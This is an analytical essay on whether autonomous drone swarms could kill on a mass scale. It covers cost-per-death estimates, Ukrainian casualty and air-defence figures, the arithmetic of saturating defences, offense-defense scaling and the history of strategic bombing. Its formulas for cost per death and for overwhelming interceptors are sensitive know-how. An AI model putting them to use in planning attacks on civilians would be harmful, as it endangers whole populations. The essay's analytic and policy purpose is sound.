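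In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018), Turchin asked whether drones could kill everyone on Earth. He started with a model he called oversimplified, which assumed ten billion people, one drone for each, no defences and perfect delivery. At $30 per drone, the price of a cheap camera drone, the swarm would cost $300 billion, which he thought was too much even for a superpower. He guessed that a superpower might pay $100 billion, so the drones would have to cost less than $10 each, and maybe less than $1. He thought mass production could bring the price down that far, since by one standard formula unit costs fall sevenfold when output rises a thousandfold.

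Turchin also set other conditions. Defences would have to lag behind, drones would need a far longer range, and a government would have to want an enormous stock of them to use against civilians. Superintelligent AI would have to arrive several years after the software for such drones, or it would be the greater danger. He judged, rather than calculated, the chance of extinction to be about 1 percent, and thought drones were more likely to contribute to a collapse during a world war. His prices now look too low. Small attack drones in Ukraine cost about $500, according to Choussat, so ten billion would cost $5 trillion.

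Choussat gives no total death toll. He argues that killing civilians takes less autonomy than fighting soldiers, which bears on how soon an indiscriminate swarm could exist. He writes that most front-line drones still have human pilots and that software usually takes over only at the end of the attack. An attacker who doesn't care whom the drones kill may be able to do without pilots sooner, but we can't infer the death toll from this, because drones that can recognise people still have to reach them.

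Choussat's prices are also hard to reconcile with Aguirre's. Drones that can search inside buildings for people typically cost tens of thousands of dollars today, and he expects a disposable version to cost thousands, if it doesn't already.

### The *Slaughterbots* exchange

Scharre had raised many of the objections to such estimates years earlier in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), where he called the film *Slaughterbots* good propaganda and "very much science fiction". He accepted that the technology existed but disputed four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes: that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defences exist, that governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark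 replied point by point in *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2018).

On mass production, they pointed out that factories were already producing the Switchblade, a small American drone for attacking people, and that the US Air Force had tested a group of 103 unarmed micro-drones in 2016. They expected production to rise dramatically once a single operator could launch thousands of drones. Production did rise, but before autonomy arrived. Russia and Ukraine have built huge numbers of small lethal drones, most of them still flown by pilots. They also assumed that governments would build such drones as weapons of mass destruction, which remains unproven.

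Scharre called the idea that people would be helpless a "farce", because the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and ensnare small drones, and chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. Russell and colleagues answered by citing the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. Britain had every reason to find a defence, but after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties its countermeasures were at most 1.5 percent effective, worse than at the start.

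Choussat writes that 75 percent of some types of drone used in Ukraine never reach their targets. Even if faults and pilots' mistakes explain some of these failures, countermeasures there stop far more than 1.5 percent of the drones. Scharre was right that defences would appear. But enough drones get through to cause most of the casualties on both sides of the war, so Russell and colleagues were right to doubt that defences would be close to complete. These defences protect armies, and neither Scharre nor Russell and colleagues had evidence about a swarm attack on a city.

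The Blitz fits poorly with predictions of mass killing. On these figures, nearly every bomber got through, yet the bombing killed a little over 40,000 civilians, or about one per sortie. A bomber could kill far more people than that under favourable conditions, so weak defences alone did not bring the toll close to the worst possible.

The dispute about terrorists is still open. Russell and colleagues expected mass-produced drones to cost less than AK-47s, and thought the Islamic State group's estimated 2015 budget of $2 billion could have bought millions of them if they were available on the black market. Scharre doubted that they would be. He agreed that nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. In his last reply, which CNAS published in February 2018, he predicted larger saturation attacks with more autonomy, but thought non-state groups were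 unlikely to reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction.

Attacks have become much larger, mainly because states launch them. *Moving Targets*, an article on drone terrorism from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, opens with Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb as a warning. A government carried out that operation against aircraft, after three years of building up a drone industry. It shows that a surprise attack with many drones can work, but not that a terrorist group could assemble hundreds of thousands of them.

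One of Russell's forecasts can be partly tested against the war in Ukraine. He told Crowder in 2017 that a wartime crash project like the Manhattan Project could probably produce miniaturised, mass-produced drones that hunt individuals in less than two years. Russia and Ukraine have now fought for more than four years, with strong reasons to do without pilots, yet people still pilot most of their small drones. This suggests that the engineering is harder than Russell thought, or that armies at war want something different from the weapon in the film. It doesn't refute his forecast, because neither country is likely to have put in as much effort as the Manhattan Project.

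Scharre said that both sides agreed on what was technically possible, and that their disagreement was as much about sociology and politics as engineering. That still seems true of the disagreement about terrorists. The number of deaths per drone is a more straightforward question, and there is now some evidence on it.

### Drone casualties in Ukraine

On 27 October 2026 Ukraine's Defence Ministry announced that Ukrainian drones had killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers since January. Rushton (2026), in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, also gives the Ukrainian General Staff's figures for September: 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or too badly wounded to return, 32,739 of them (about 71 percent) by drones. Choussat puts the share for the war at 80 percent.

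In *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, Thomas (2026) quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, who gives a higher figure of 95 percent. That is a share of strikes rather than casualties, and a strike may hit a vehicle or hurt nobody.

All these counts of Russian losses come from Ukraine, which has an interest in high figures. The ministry says that every hit is on video in Delta, the army's combat data system, and that Brave1, a government technology body, verifies it. But units earn points for verified hits and exchange the points for drones and other equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many hits as they can. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, argues that the true toll is higher because his pilots count only losses confirmed in Delta.

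Brovdi's force counted 2,699 Russian infantry killed or wounded in the first five days of October, according to *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago* (Mukhina, 2026). That is about 540 a day, while the Ukrainian General Staff's September figures imply about 1,540 a day from all causes. The ratio fits Brovdi's claim that his force inflicts roughly a third of Russian losses, but all these figures come from the Ukrainian military and may rest on the same videos.

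Two officials have also given figures for the cost of inflicting these casualties. In June Brovdi told Reuters that eliminating one Russian soldier cost his force about $918 (ForUA, *У ЗСУ назвали вартість знищення одного окупанта за допомогою дронів*, 2026). In August the Defence Ministry said that hitting one enemy soldier cost about $3,000 (RBC-Ukraine, *У Міноборони розповіли, скільки витрачають грошей на знищення техніки росіян*, 2026). These figures are too far apart to describe the same thing. Brovdi's force is a small part of the army and has some of its best pilots, and the two officials may have counted different costs.

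The ministry's figure also covers soldiers who survived. There are no official statistics on what share of Russian casualties die, but UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded* gives Ukrainian estimates of 62 percent, from President Zelenskyy, and up to 70 percent, from senior commanders. Both are very high for a modern war. If they apply to drone casualties, the ministry's $3,000 becomes roughly $4,300 to $4,800 per death.

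They would also mean that Ukrainian drones killed about 190,000 to 210,000 soldiers in ten months. On Ukraine's count, small drones have already killed more than twice as many people as gas did in the First World War. A great many pilots did this, mostly by attacking a few soldiers at a time. This shows that small drones can kill very large numbers of people, but not that a swarm could do so in one attack.

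### How far the $400 figure moves

The share of casualties that drones cause is a poor measure of how often a drone hits, because the share would rise if artillery fired less, even if the drones got no better. Choussat's figure that 75 percent of drones never arrive is more useful, because it implies that 25 percent do. He doesn't say which types of drone the figure covers, so it is only a rough guide.

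Aguirre's reasoning then becomes a short formula:

Cost per death = (price of a drone × 2) ÷ (share that reach a target × share of those hit who die)

The 2 is the allowance for delivery. Aguirre's 50 percent success rate represents both shares in the denominator together. The table changes one input at a time, keeping the earlier changes.

| Assumption | Cost per death | Deaths for $40 million |
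|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's estimate: $100 per drone, half of them kill | $400 | 100,000 |
| Only a quarter reach a target, and each of those kills | $800 | 50,000 |
| Each drone costs $500, Choussat's price for Ukraine | $4,000 | 10,000 |
| Only 62 to 70 percent of the people hit die | $5,700–$6,500 | 6,200–7,000 |

The observed hit rate only doubles the cost, while the price of the drone multiplies it by five. The last row is near the $4,300 to $4,800 that the ministry's figure implies, although some of this agreement must be luck, since the delivery allowance is Aguirre's guess. If Brovdi's $918 is right and counts only deaths, Aguirre was off by little more than a factor of two. On battlefield evidence, the $400 figure is too low by a factor of between two and sixteen.

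That is a large error, but many states could still afford such a weapon. At $6,500 per death, the 100,000 deaths in Aguirre's example would cost $650 million. Cost alone is therefore a weak objection to the claim that swarms could kill on this scale.

### What the calculation leaves out

Shelter is probably the most important omission. At any moment, most people in a city are inside a building or a vehicle, and once an attack begins, the rest have reason to take shelter and warn others by phone. Choussat expects drones to follow people indoors, but that requires the more expensive drones. If a drone costs $5,000 instead of $500 and nothing else changes, the cost in the last row of the table rises to about $57,000 to $65,000 per death, or around $6 billion for 100,000 deaths.

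People are also spread out unevenly, so some drones would go after the same victim while others found nobody, and small drones cannot fly far to correct this. Turchin's model omits this problem because it multiplies the number of drones built by one death, the most that a single drone can cause. Coordination between drones would reduce the waste, which is one reason a true swarm might kill more people than the same number of separate drones. Nobody knows how many more, because armed forces have used only small swarms in combat.

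The total could be higher or lower depending on medical care. Wounded soldiers in Ukraine often die because drones make it too dangerous to fetch them, so the 62 to 70 percent may be too high for a city with hospitals nearby. But no city's hospitals could treat tens of thousands of wounded in a day. Choussat expects the aftermath to be worse than the attack if continuing danger keeps food and medical help from reaching survivors. None of the cost estimates includes such deaths, and there is no good evidence on how long a swarm could sustain that danger.

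Producing and storing enough drones is a separate problem. At the hit and death rates in the last row, causing 100,000 deaths would take about 570,000 to 650,000 drones, compared with 200,000 on Aguirre's assumptions. On the Ukrainian figures, drone warfare along the whole front takes about five months to cause that many deaths. Ukraine can use its drones as factories deliver them and change the design when the enemy finds a countermeasure. The owner of a swarm would have to build the whole stock in advance, store it, replace ageing batteries and outdated parts, and have nearly all of it working on the same day. The price per drone excludes this upkeep, which would recur every year the owner kept the swarm ready.

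### Trenches, cities and a film

It is also a mistake to apply figures from the trenches to a city. Russian military bloggers estimate that soldiers who reach certain parts of the front survive an average of 20 to 35 minutes, according to CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones*. Even if this is accurate, it describes soldiers ordered across open ground that enemy pilots watch all day. Rushton reports that this "kill zone" is now up to 20 kilometres deep. People in a city would not be advancing towards the drones, and a swarm would not have a skilled pilot for each victim.

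The figures from Ukraine could also be too low for a city. Soldiers have jammers, nets, training and some idea of what is coming, but civilians would have almost none of these on the first day, so more than a quarter of the drones might reach someone. The figures are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit, and anyone who uses them should say which of these differences they expect to matter more.

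*Slaughterbots* has probably shaped expectations more than any of the calculations. Kallenborn counted more than 70 million views by the end of 2018. In the film, an executive claims that a $25 million order of drones can kill half a city. At $400 per death, the order would kill 62,500 people, so the claim roughly matches Aguirre's estimate if the city is fairly small. With the figures in the last row of the table, it would kill about 4,000. The film illustrates Russell's point about numbers, but it isn't evidence of how often real drones would hit their targets, because the film-makers added all the drones in post-production.

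## Testing the defences: how many drones get through

The cost estimates in the last section are based on half or a quarter of the drones getting through. In a real attack, that share depends on how many drones are sent, because defenders can engage only a limited number before they run out of time, crews or ammunition.

### The arithmetic of saturation

Suppose an attacker sends N drones. The defence can engage at most C of them, once each, and each engagement succeeds with probability p. On average,

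Drones that get through = N − p × min(N, C)

where min(N, C) is the smaller of the two numbers. If 100 drones meet a defence that can engage 200 and succeeds nine times in ten, 10 get through. If it can engage only 60, it stops 54 and the other 46 get through.

Saturation begins when N exceeds C. Up to that point, only one in every ten extra drones gets through this defence, but beyond it they all do. Much of the case for very large swarms depends on this jump, so C matters at least as much as p.

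Most countries defend in layers, for example with fighter aircraft far out and guns close to the target. If no layer is saturated, the number of drones getting through is N multiplied by the failure rate of each layer. Three layers that each stop 60 percent let through 6.4 percent of the drones (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), so several mediocre layers can together make a good defence. A saturated layer stops only p × C drones, and the rest go on to the next layer, which may then be saturated too.

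### One night over Ukraine

On the night of 13–14 May 2026, Russia launched 675 drones and 56 missiles at Ukraine. Ukrinform's *Air defense neutralizes 41 missiles, 652 drones in massive overnight attack* gives the Ukrainian Air Force's preliminary count of 652 drones shot down or suppressed and 23 drone hits, a success rate of 96.6 percent. If the defence had capacity to spare, p in the formula was 0.966.

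But 23 drones would also have got through a defence that never missed and could engage only 652. One night's figures aren't enough to tell the two defences apart. Against a larger attack of 1,350 drones, the defence that misses a fixed share would let about 46 through, and the one that can engage only 652 would let 698 through.

The table shows how the result changes with p and C, for the real attack and for one ten times as large.

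| Success rate (p) | Capacity (C) | Get through out of 675 | Get through out of 6,750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96.6% | No limit | 23 | 230 |
| 90% | No limit | 68 | 675 |
| 75% | No limit | 169 | 1,688 |
| 50% | No limit | 338 | 3,375 |
| 96.6% | 1,000 | 23 | 5,784 |
| 96.6% | 500 | 192 | 6,267 |

With a capacity of 1,000, the defence looks nearly perfect against the actual attack but stops only about one in seven drones in the larger one. A good record against hundreds of drones is therefore weak evidence of how a defence would perform against thousands.

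Militarnyi's *Russia Launches Over 1,400 Drones Against Ukraine in One Day* (2026) reports that Ukraine stopped 1,362 of the 1,567 drones Russia launched in two waves, or 87 percent. The rate was lower in the count up to the evening of 13 May, when Ukraine had stopped 710 of 892 drones, or 80 percent (Shumilin, 2026, *Russian Defence Ministry data indicates Ukraine launched record number of drones*). Taken alone, that earlier count could suggest a defence reaching its limit.

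The 710 was probably an incomplete count. *Mutual escalation of air strikes. Day 1546 of the war* (2026), from the Polish state research institute OSW, gives Ukrainian totals for the whole week of 3,022 drones launched and 2,834 stopped. Subtracting the two waves leaves 1,472 stopped out of 1,455 launched, which is impossible. Officials later gave higher rates too. NV's *Ukrainian air defenses held against 1,500-strong saturation drone attack* reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's Defence Ministry, put the share of drones stopped at about 95 percent. DW, the German broadcaster, reported President Zelenskyy's figure of over 93 percent for drones and missiles together.

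### How the figures and the formula can mislead

All these figures come from a government at war. On 12 May Fedorov, then defence minister, told journalists that the rate was around 90 percent. OSW reports that in an interview published on 16 May, he said the true rate ranged from 50 to 75 percent, depending on the attack. OSW takes the lower figure as an admission that the armed forces inflate their statistics, and notes that Ukraine's commander-in-chief made a similar admission to Western officials in August 2024.

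If Fedorov's lower range applied to the night of 13–14 May, between 169 and 338 drones would have got through, yet the Air Force counted 23 hits. Some of the others could have crashed in fields or missed their targets. Fedorov also gave the interview alongside Germany's defence minister, and a government seeking more air defences has some reason to stress the gaps in its existing ones. The true interception rate may well be below the official one, but it seems unlikely that more than a hundred extra drones got through in one night with so little recorded damage.

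Even if every count is accurate, the share of drones that get through depends on whether decoys are included. Massa (2026), in *Ukraine*, estimates that about 500 of some 1,400 drones in the May attacks were decoys. If the same proportion held for the 675, about 434 carried warheads, and 23 hits would be 5.3 percent of the armed drones, compared with 3.4 percent of all the drones. Decoys also use up interception attempts, so they help an attacker even when the defence stops all of them.

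The formula also doesn't show how widely results can vary. If each engagement succeeds or fails independently, a defence with p at 0.966 will nearly always let between 14 and 32 of 675 drones through. If the engagements depend on the same radar network or the same clear weather, the average can still be 23, but with fewer drones getting through on most nights and far more on a few, which matters if the attacker can choose the night. In a layered defence, shared weaknesses can also raise the average. If all three of the 60 percent layers miss the same drones, 40 percent get through instead of 6.4 percent.

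Capacity also depends on place and time. The drones in May came from several directions and took all night to arrive, and together with the missiles they hit 24 locations. Ukraine's electronic warfare chief thinks this gives the defenders time to react (see the first section). A swarm that reached one city all at once would meet only the defences nearby and ready, so a national figure for a whole night overstates C for such an attack.

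### The record in Ukraine, Israel and the Gulf

Ukraine's interception rate fell during 2025 and then partly recovered. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, reports that it fell from 98 percent in February to 80 percent in October. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XI* gives 84 percent for November. In September, in the largest attack of the year to that point, Russia sent 805 drones and decoys and Ukraine stopped 747, or 93 percent, according to Air Force figures in DT Next.

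Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII* reports that the interception rate was back to 91.5 percent by May 2026. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counts more launches that month (8,150 against Welsch's 7,503) but reports almost the same rate in *Ukrainian air defense intercepted nearly 92% of drones amid intensified aerial attacks*. Both rely on the Air Force's reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if the sources were independent.

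Welsch found that Russia's large attacks had so far achieved no more than smaller ones spread across the regions. On 2 June, another night of heavy attack, Ukraine stopped 92 percent of the drones. So there is no clear sign that Russia has saturated the defences of the country as a whole, even though it launched 948 drones on its biggest day, 24 March 2026, according to Meduza's *Ukraine sends 992 drones at Russia in a single day* (2026).

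UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold, Launching 2,800 in August* reports that Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 2,800 in August. The Ukrainian Air Force's spokesman estimated that Ukraine could stop up to 95 percent of the older Shaheds but only around 60 percent of the faster jet-powered drones. An attacker can therefore lower the interception rate, p, as well as raise the number of drones, N.

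The defence seems to have recovered some of this. *Russia attacks Ukraine with missiles and 172 drones* (NV, 2026) reports that Russia launched 172 drones on 7 November, 137 of them jet-powered, and that Ukraine stopped 149. Even if Ukraine stopped all 35 slower drones, it stopped at least 114 of the jet-powered ones, or 83 percent. This was one night and a fairly small attack, so it may not be typical.

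Ukraine's attacks on Russia have grown larger still. Russia reported 1,336 Ukrainian drones in one night in November, according to ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026). But Russia usually reports only the drones it says it shot down, so nobody can calculate from its figures what share of drones got through. OSW judged in May that sending more drones had not made the attacks much more effective, especially around Moscow.

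Israel's record against drones is better than Ukraine's. In April 2024 Iran launched about 170 drones at Israel, together with missiles, and the Israeli military said that none of the drones entered Israeli territory. Iran launched around 1,000 drones in the war of June 2025, and the Israeli military reported an interception rate above 99 percent. These drones had to fly more than 1,000 kilometres, which gave Israel and its allies hours to find them. Defenders would not have that time if a swarm were released close to a city.

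In the 2026 fighting around the Gulf, the defenders' main problem was the price and supply of their interceptors. Welsch writes that the war between the United States and Iran used up a large share of the world's available interceptors for ballistic missiles. Ukraine, which needs the same interceptors, stopped only 17 percent of Russia's ballistic missiles in April, down from an average of 37 percent in the first quarter. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026) thinks the shortage probably explains the drop. A defence's C can therefore be large at the start of a war and fall as its stocks run down.

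### What it costs to stop a drone

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop one drone divided by what the attacker spends to send it. Because some interceptors miss, stopping a drone costs roughly the price of one interceptor divided by its chance of success.

Choussat notes that near the Strait of Hormuz, the United States spends millions of dollars to intercept Shaheds that cost tens of thousands. A Patriot PAC-3 missile costs about $4 million, so even if every missile hits, the defender spends about 80 times the price of a $50,000 drone to shoot it down.

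Ukraine responds with interceptor drones, small aircraft that fly into an incoming drone or explode beside it. Each costs a few thousand dollars. If, for illustration, each costs $3,000 and half succeed, stopping a $50,000 Shahed costs $6,000 on average, and the ratio of defence cost to attack cost falls to about 1 to 8. Fedorov called these interceptors "cheaper, faster, and scalable", according to UNN's *Ukraine doubles efficiency of intercepting Shahed drones with interceptor UAVs* (2026). Beskrestnov said they accounted for more than 30 percent of the drones stopped in the May attacks, and Welsch reports an order for 8,000 of one type.

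The faster, jet-powered drones have reduced this saving. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine increasingly has to use scarce Patriot missiles and other expensive defences against them.

Cheap interceptors also help much less against the small drones that most accounts of an indiscriminate swarm describe. Spending $6,000 to destroy a drone costs less than a Shahed but 12 times as much as a $500 drone. Choussat says this is why defenders in Ukraine physically intercept small drones only as a last resort. The Shahed figures are the best available on large attacks, but they cover the kind of drone that is easiest to stop for less than it costs.

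A poor ratio doesn't settle the matter, since the defender may be far richer than the attacker and may gladly spend $6,000 to save a life. Suppose the attacker has a budget of Bₐ and pays a for each drone, while the defender has a budget of B_d and pays d for each engagement. The attacker can afford more drones than the defender can engage when

d ÷ a > B_d ÷ Bₐ

At a cost ratio of 12 to 1, a defender that can spend 20 times as much as the attacker still has enough interceptors, provided they are in the right place.

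### What changes when drones fly themselves

Choussat calls jamming the most important defence against drones throughout the war in Ukraine. A drone with no remote pilot has no control link to jam, and if it can also navigate without satellite signals, the defender has to destroy it or physically block it.

When a defence stops nearly every drone, losing a small part of it can multiply the damage. The Air Force's figure of 652 drones stopped includes those that electronic warfare suppressed. If jamming accounted for one in ten of these and no longer worked, another 65 drones would have survived. Unless another defence caught them, the number getting through would have risen from 23 to 88.

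Autonomy can also help the defender. Automatic guns and interceptors need fewer trained crews, which raises C, but they also add to the pressure on human command described earlier. Kallenborn, in *Swords and Shields*, expects defensive autonomous weapons to be cheaper than offensive ones because they don't have to travel and can work on ground their owner knows. The defender can also shape that ground to confuse an attacking machine. He leaves open which side gains more, because designers can add autonomy to almost any weapon.

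Microwave weapons could change this calculation most, because a single burst can disable the electronics of several drones, so C would no longer be based on one drone per engagement. In March 2024 General Erik Kurilla, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, urged the Senate to invest in microwave weapons against swarms, according to The Cipher Brief. In April 2025 Britain's Ministry of Defence said that soldiers had brought down two swarms in one engagement with a radio-frequency weapon, and more than 100 drones across all the trials. In August 2025 Epirus, an American company, said its microwave weapon had disabled all 61 drones in a demonstration, 49 of them at once.

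These results are encouraging, but the makers and their customers announced them, and the groups of drones were small. The weapons also have short ranges, so one that protects an airfield may cover only a few streets of a city. Choussat expects buildings to weaken its effect further.

Lasers solve the problem of ammunition. Britain's Ministry of Defence estimates that a shot from its DragonFire laser costs about £10, which would compare well with the price of even the cheapest drone. But a laser has to hold its beam on one target before turning to the next, so too many drones arriving at once could still overwhelm it.

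### Can anyone defend a whole city?

Choussat's main argument against relying on defences is that cities are too large to cover. People move in the open, buildings block interceptors' line of sight, and falling debris or stray shots may hurt people below. Defenders must also install their nets and weapons beforehand, where an attacker can study them. He accepts that a state might protect its bases and government offices, but argues that it could not protect all the places where its people live.

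By rough arithmetic, having to defend every city adds far more to a country's costs than the price difference between interceptors and drones. The last section estimated that killing 100,000 people might take up to 650,000 small drones and cost about $650 million. One $3,000 interceptor for each drone would cost $1.95 billion, three times as much, which a rich country could afford. But the attacker chooses which city to attack, so a country with 50 large cities that cannot move interceptors between them in time needs the same stock in each, at a total cost of nearly $98 billion.

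Defenders could reduce or share this cost. The $98 billion figure falls in proportion to the price of an engagement, so a gun or microwave weapon that stopped a drone for $300 would bring it under $10 billion. Longer-range interceptors could cover several towns. Ukraine is also spreading the work beyond its armed forces. Welsch reports that 27 companies have joined a pilot scheme to run their own air defence units, and that local authorities have instructions to help pay for interceptors, radar and automated gun turrets.

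A defence also doesn't need to be perfect to be worth having. Ukraine's Defence Ministry aims to stop 95 percent of long-range drones, and going from 91.5 to 95 percent would cut the number getting through by two-fifths. A defence that stopped half of a swarm might save tens of thousands of people. It would not remove the threat by itself, because an attacker who knew the interception rate could build twice as many drones.

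### When more spending helps the defender

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) study what happens when both sides keep adding weapons. They define the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's, and examine whether F rises or falls as both investments grow together. In their models of ground invasions and the search for undiscovered software flaws, F first rises and later falls, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

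Their model of an invasion shows why. It has a border with ten crossing points, each with room for one unit of force. The attacker loses two soldiers for every defender at the point it attacks. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own.

If each side has an army of 1 unit, the defender has 0.1 at each point. The attacker sends its whole army to one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. With 2 units each, the attacker gets 1.2 through at two points. With 4 each, it gets 0.8 through. With 5 each, nothing gets through, because the defender has 0.5 at every point, which is enough to destroy a whole attacking unit. The ratio between the armies is the same in all four cases.

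Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce this pattern. A fully defended point must be safe from attack. The defender must be able to defend every point fully if it spends enough. If it spends less, the attacker must be able to find gaps. The attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point, but achieve something if it succeeds at even one.

They thought missile defence probably fails the second condition. In a simple model of a ship under attack, the expected number of hits is

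Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor hits its missile, and Q the chance that a surviving missile hits the ship. With two interceptors per missile, P at one half and Q at 1, ten missiles score 2.5 hits and a thousand score 250. More weapons on both sides always mean more hits, because interceptors get in one another's way before they can form a wall around the ship.

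Defensive drones might do better. They can hover, coordinate their movements and attack several incoming drones in turn, so enough of them could conceivably fill the air around the site they are defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered it "plausible but far from certain" that drone swarms would follow the offensive-then-defensive pattern. They noted that their result matters less if guns or weapons that cover an area do more of the defending. Their model also has only one round, so it leaves out reinforcements and later waves.

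The size of the target matters a great deal in this theory. A warship or missile base is small, and its owner might find it worth the money to fill the gaps around it. A country's cities are more like a border with thousands of crossing points, so adding drones would probably keep favouring the attacker for much longer. This suggests that good counter-drone defences will protect armed forces before they protect civilians. An indiscriminate swarm could then still kill large numbers of people after it had lost any chance of disarming its enemy.

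*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) reaches a more hopeful result for defenders. It models many attackers who each have to get past a series of defences before being detected, and finds that a small gain in the defender's speed relative to the attacker's can offset an exponential increase in the number of attacks. Similarly, in the layered arithmetic above, two or three more layers that each stop 60 percent of drones would cancel out a tenfold increase in drones. But this holds only while no layer is saturated, and an air defence battery, unlike software that checks logins, can run out of missiles.

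### How long an advantage lasts

Philip Breedlove, NATO's former supreme commander, told The Cipher Brief that war consists of new weapons, reactions to them, and reactions to those reactions. The attacker's advantage therefore has to last long enough to win.

Let N₀ be the number of drones an attacker can send in the first attack, and C₀ the number the defence can engage. If attacks grow by a fraction g each month and capacity by a larger fraction h, the defence catches up after

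t = ln(N₀ ÷ C₀) ÷ ln((1 + h) ÷ (1 + g)) months

where ln is the natural logarithm. If h is no larger than g, it never catches up. So the attacker's advantage lasts through a war of T months only if t is greater than T, or if attacks grow at least as fast as the defence. Price matters here because it limits both rates. An attacker with a fixed budget can keep increasing its attacks only if its drones keep getting cheaper, and the same is true of the defender's interceptors.

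In Ukraine, deliveries of interceptor drones rose 2.6 times in four months, while Russia's monthly Shahed launches rose by 35 percent, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Plans to Intercept 95% of Russian Air Threats*. (UNN reports Fedorov as saying that launches rose 35 percent every month, but that would more than triple them in four months, and Welsch counted only 14 percent more in May than in April.) At UNITED24 Media's rates, an attacker that began with twice as many drones as the defence could engage would lose its lead in a little over four months, and one that began with ten times as many would lose it in 14 months.

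Interceptor deliveries are only one part of capacity, and no industry can multiply its output at that rate for long. But even at slower rates, the time a lead lasts would grow only with the logarithm of its initial size. Increasing the initial lead fivefold, from 2:1 to 10:1, would only about triple that time.

The same reasoning applies below saturation, where the number getting through is N × (1 − p). Between October 2025 and May 2026, the share of drones Ukraine failed to stop fell from 20 percent to 8.5 percent, so the number getting through fell from 1,077 to 634 even though Russia's monthly launches rose by about two-fifths. To keep that number at 1,077, Russia would have had to launch about 12,700 drones in May rather than 7,503. But neither side has kept an advantage for long. Jet-powered drones then gave Russia a new one, and if the November attack is typical, Ukraine reversed much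 of it within about three months.

All this applies to a war long enough for repeated attacks. An attacker that used its whole stock against a city on the first night would need only N₀ to exceed C₀ by a wide margin, so only growth before the war would matter. A stockpile of hundreds of thousands of drones would take time to build and be hard to hide, and each year it spent in storage would give the defender another year to prepare. But the defender would have to prepare for drones it had never fought, whereas Ukraine's defences improved largely because Russia attacked them every night.

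## Testing decisiveness: would mass killing win the war

Suppose a swarm gets past the defences and kills 100,000 people in a city. The enemy still has its army, its missiles and probably its government. The attacker could then win by destroying the enemy's forces, by seizing and holding the ground it wants, or by hurting civilians until their government surrenders.

### Which route a swarm could serve

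On a front line that civilians have fled, it may hardly matter that a swarm that attacks any human being can't tell soldiers from civilians. But drones built only to attack people would do little damage to a warship or a missile in a silo, and they would endanger the attacker's own advancing troops. Killing many soldiers also doesn't necessarily end a war, at least when it takes months. Russia has kept fighting despite the hundreds of thousands of casualties that Ukraine says its drones have caused.

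Drones are even less useful for holding ground. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* (2026), an assessment of what air power can achieve, points out that holding territory requires people to be there, whereas aircraft get their speed and reach from not being present. A swarm still hunting for people would also keep the attacker's own soldiers and officials out of the city.

Most attackers want something that mass killing would spoil. Small explosive charges might leave a city's factories standing, but factories are worth little without the people who know how to run them. An attacker that hoped to win over the population, or to keep neutral countries neutral, would probably lose that chance on the first day. The exception is an attacker that wants land without its inhabitants, but it would still have to beat the defending army.

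An indiscriminate swarm is therefore best suited to forcing a surrender. Roughly, a government keeps fighting as long as

p × B > H

where B is how much it values what the war is about, p is its chance of keeping that by fighting on, and H is the further harm that surrender would spare it. An attacker can raise H by hurting civilians (punishment) or lower p by defeating the enemy's military plans (denial). If B is 100 and p is one half, the government will put up with any H below 50. The attacker could make it give in by raising H above 50. With H at only 20, it could get the same result by cutting the government's chance of success below one in five.

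H includes only future harm, so an attacker that used every drone on the first night would have no threat left to bargain with. H is also small if the government expects the killing to continue after it surrenders, and an attacker that has just massacred a city will have trouble convincing it otherwise. The massacre may also raise B, because people who thought they were fighting over a province may decide that they are fighting to survive.

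### What bombing was supposed to do

People have hoped to end wars quickly from the air almost since the first bombers. The Italian general Giulio Douhet argued in 1921 that aircraft could fly past armies and navies, strike a country's industry and population, and force it to surrender without a ground campaign. Hugh Trenchard, the first head of Britain's Royal Air Force, had estimated that bombing's effect on morale was 20 times its material effect. American instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School had a more mechanical theory, that a modern economy is so interconnected that it would collapse if bombers destroyed a few important points in it.

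Just Security compares these predictions with the findings of the US Strategic Bombing Survey of 1945. German arms production rose through 1944 despite the bombing, although later attacks on oil and transport hurt the war economy. Civilian morale fell sharply, as Douhet and Trenchard had expected, but this did not by itself lead to political collapse or surrender. Frightened and exhausted people may have no way to make their government stop fighting.

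The best-known systematic test is *Bombing to Win* (1996) by Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago. It compares strategic air campaigns from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War. Pape put the number of cases at 40 in a 2022 article, *Hammer and Anvil*, though a summary of the book gives "over thirty". For each case, he asked whether military pressure made the target accept the attacker's political demands, and how much of that pressure came from bombing rather than from armies or navies. He studied Germany, Japan, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq in detail.

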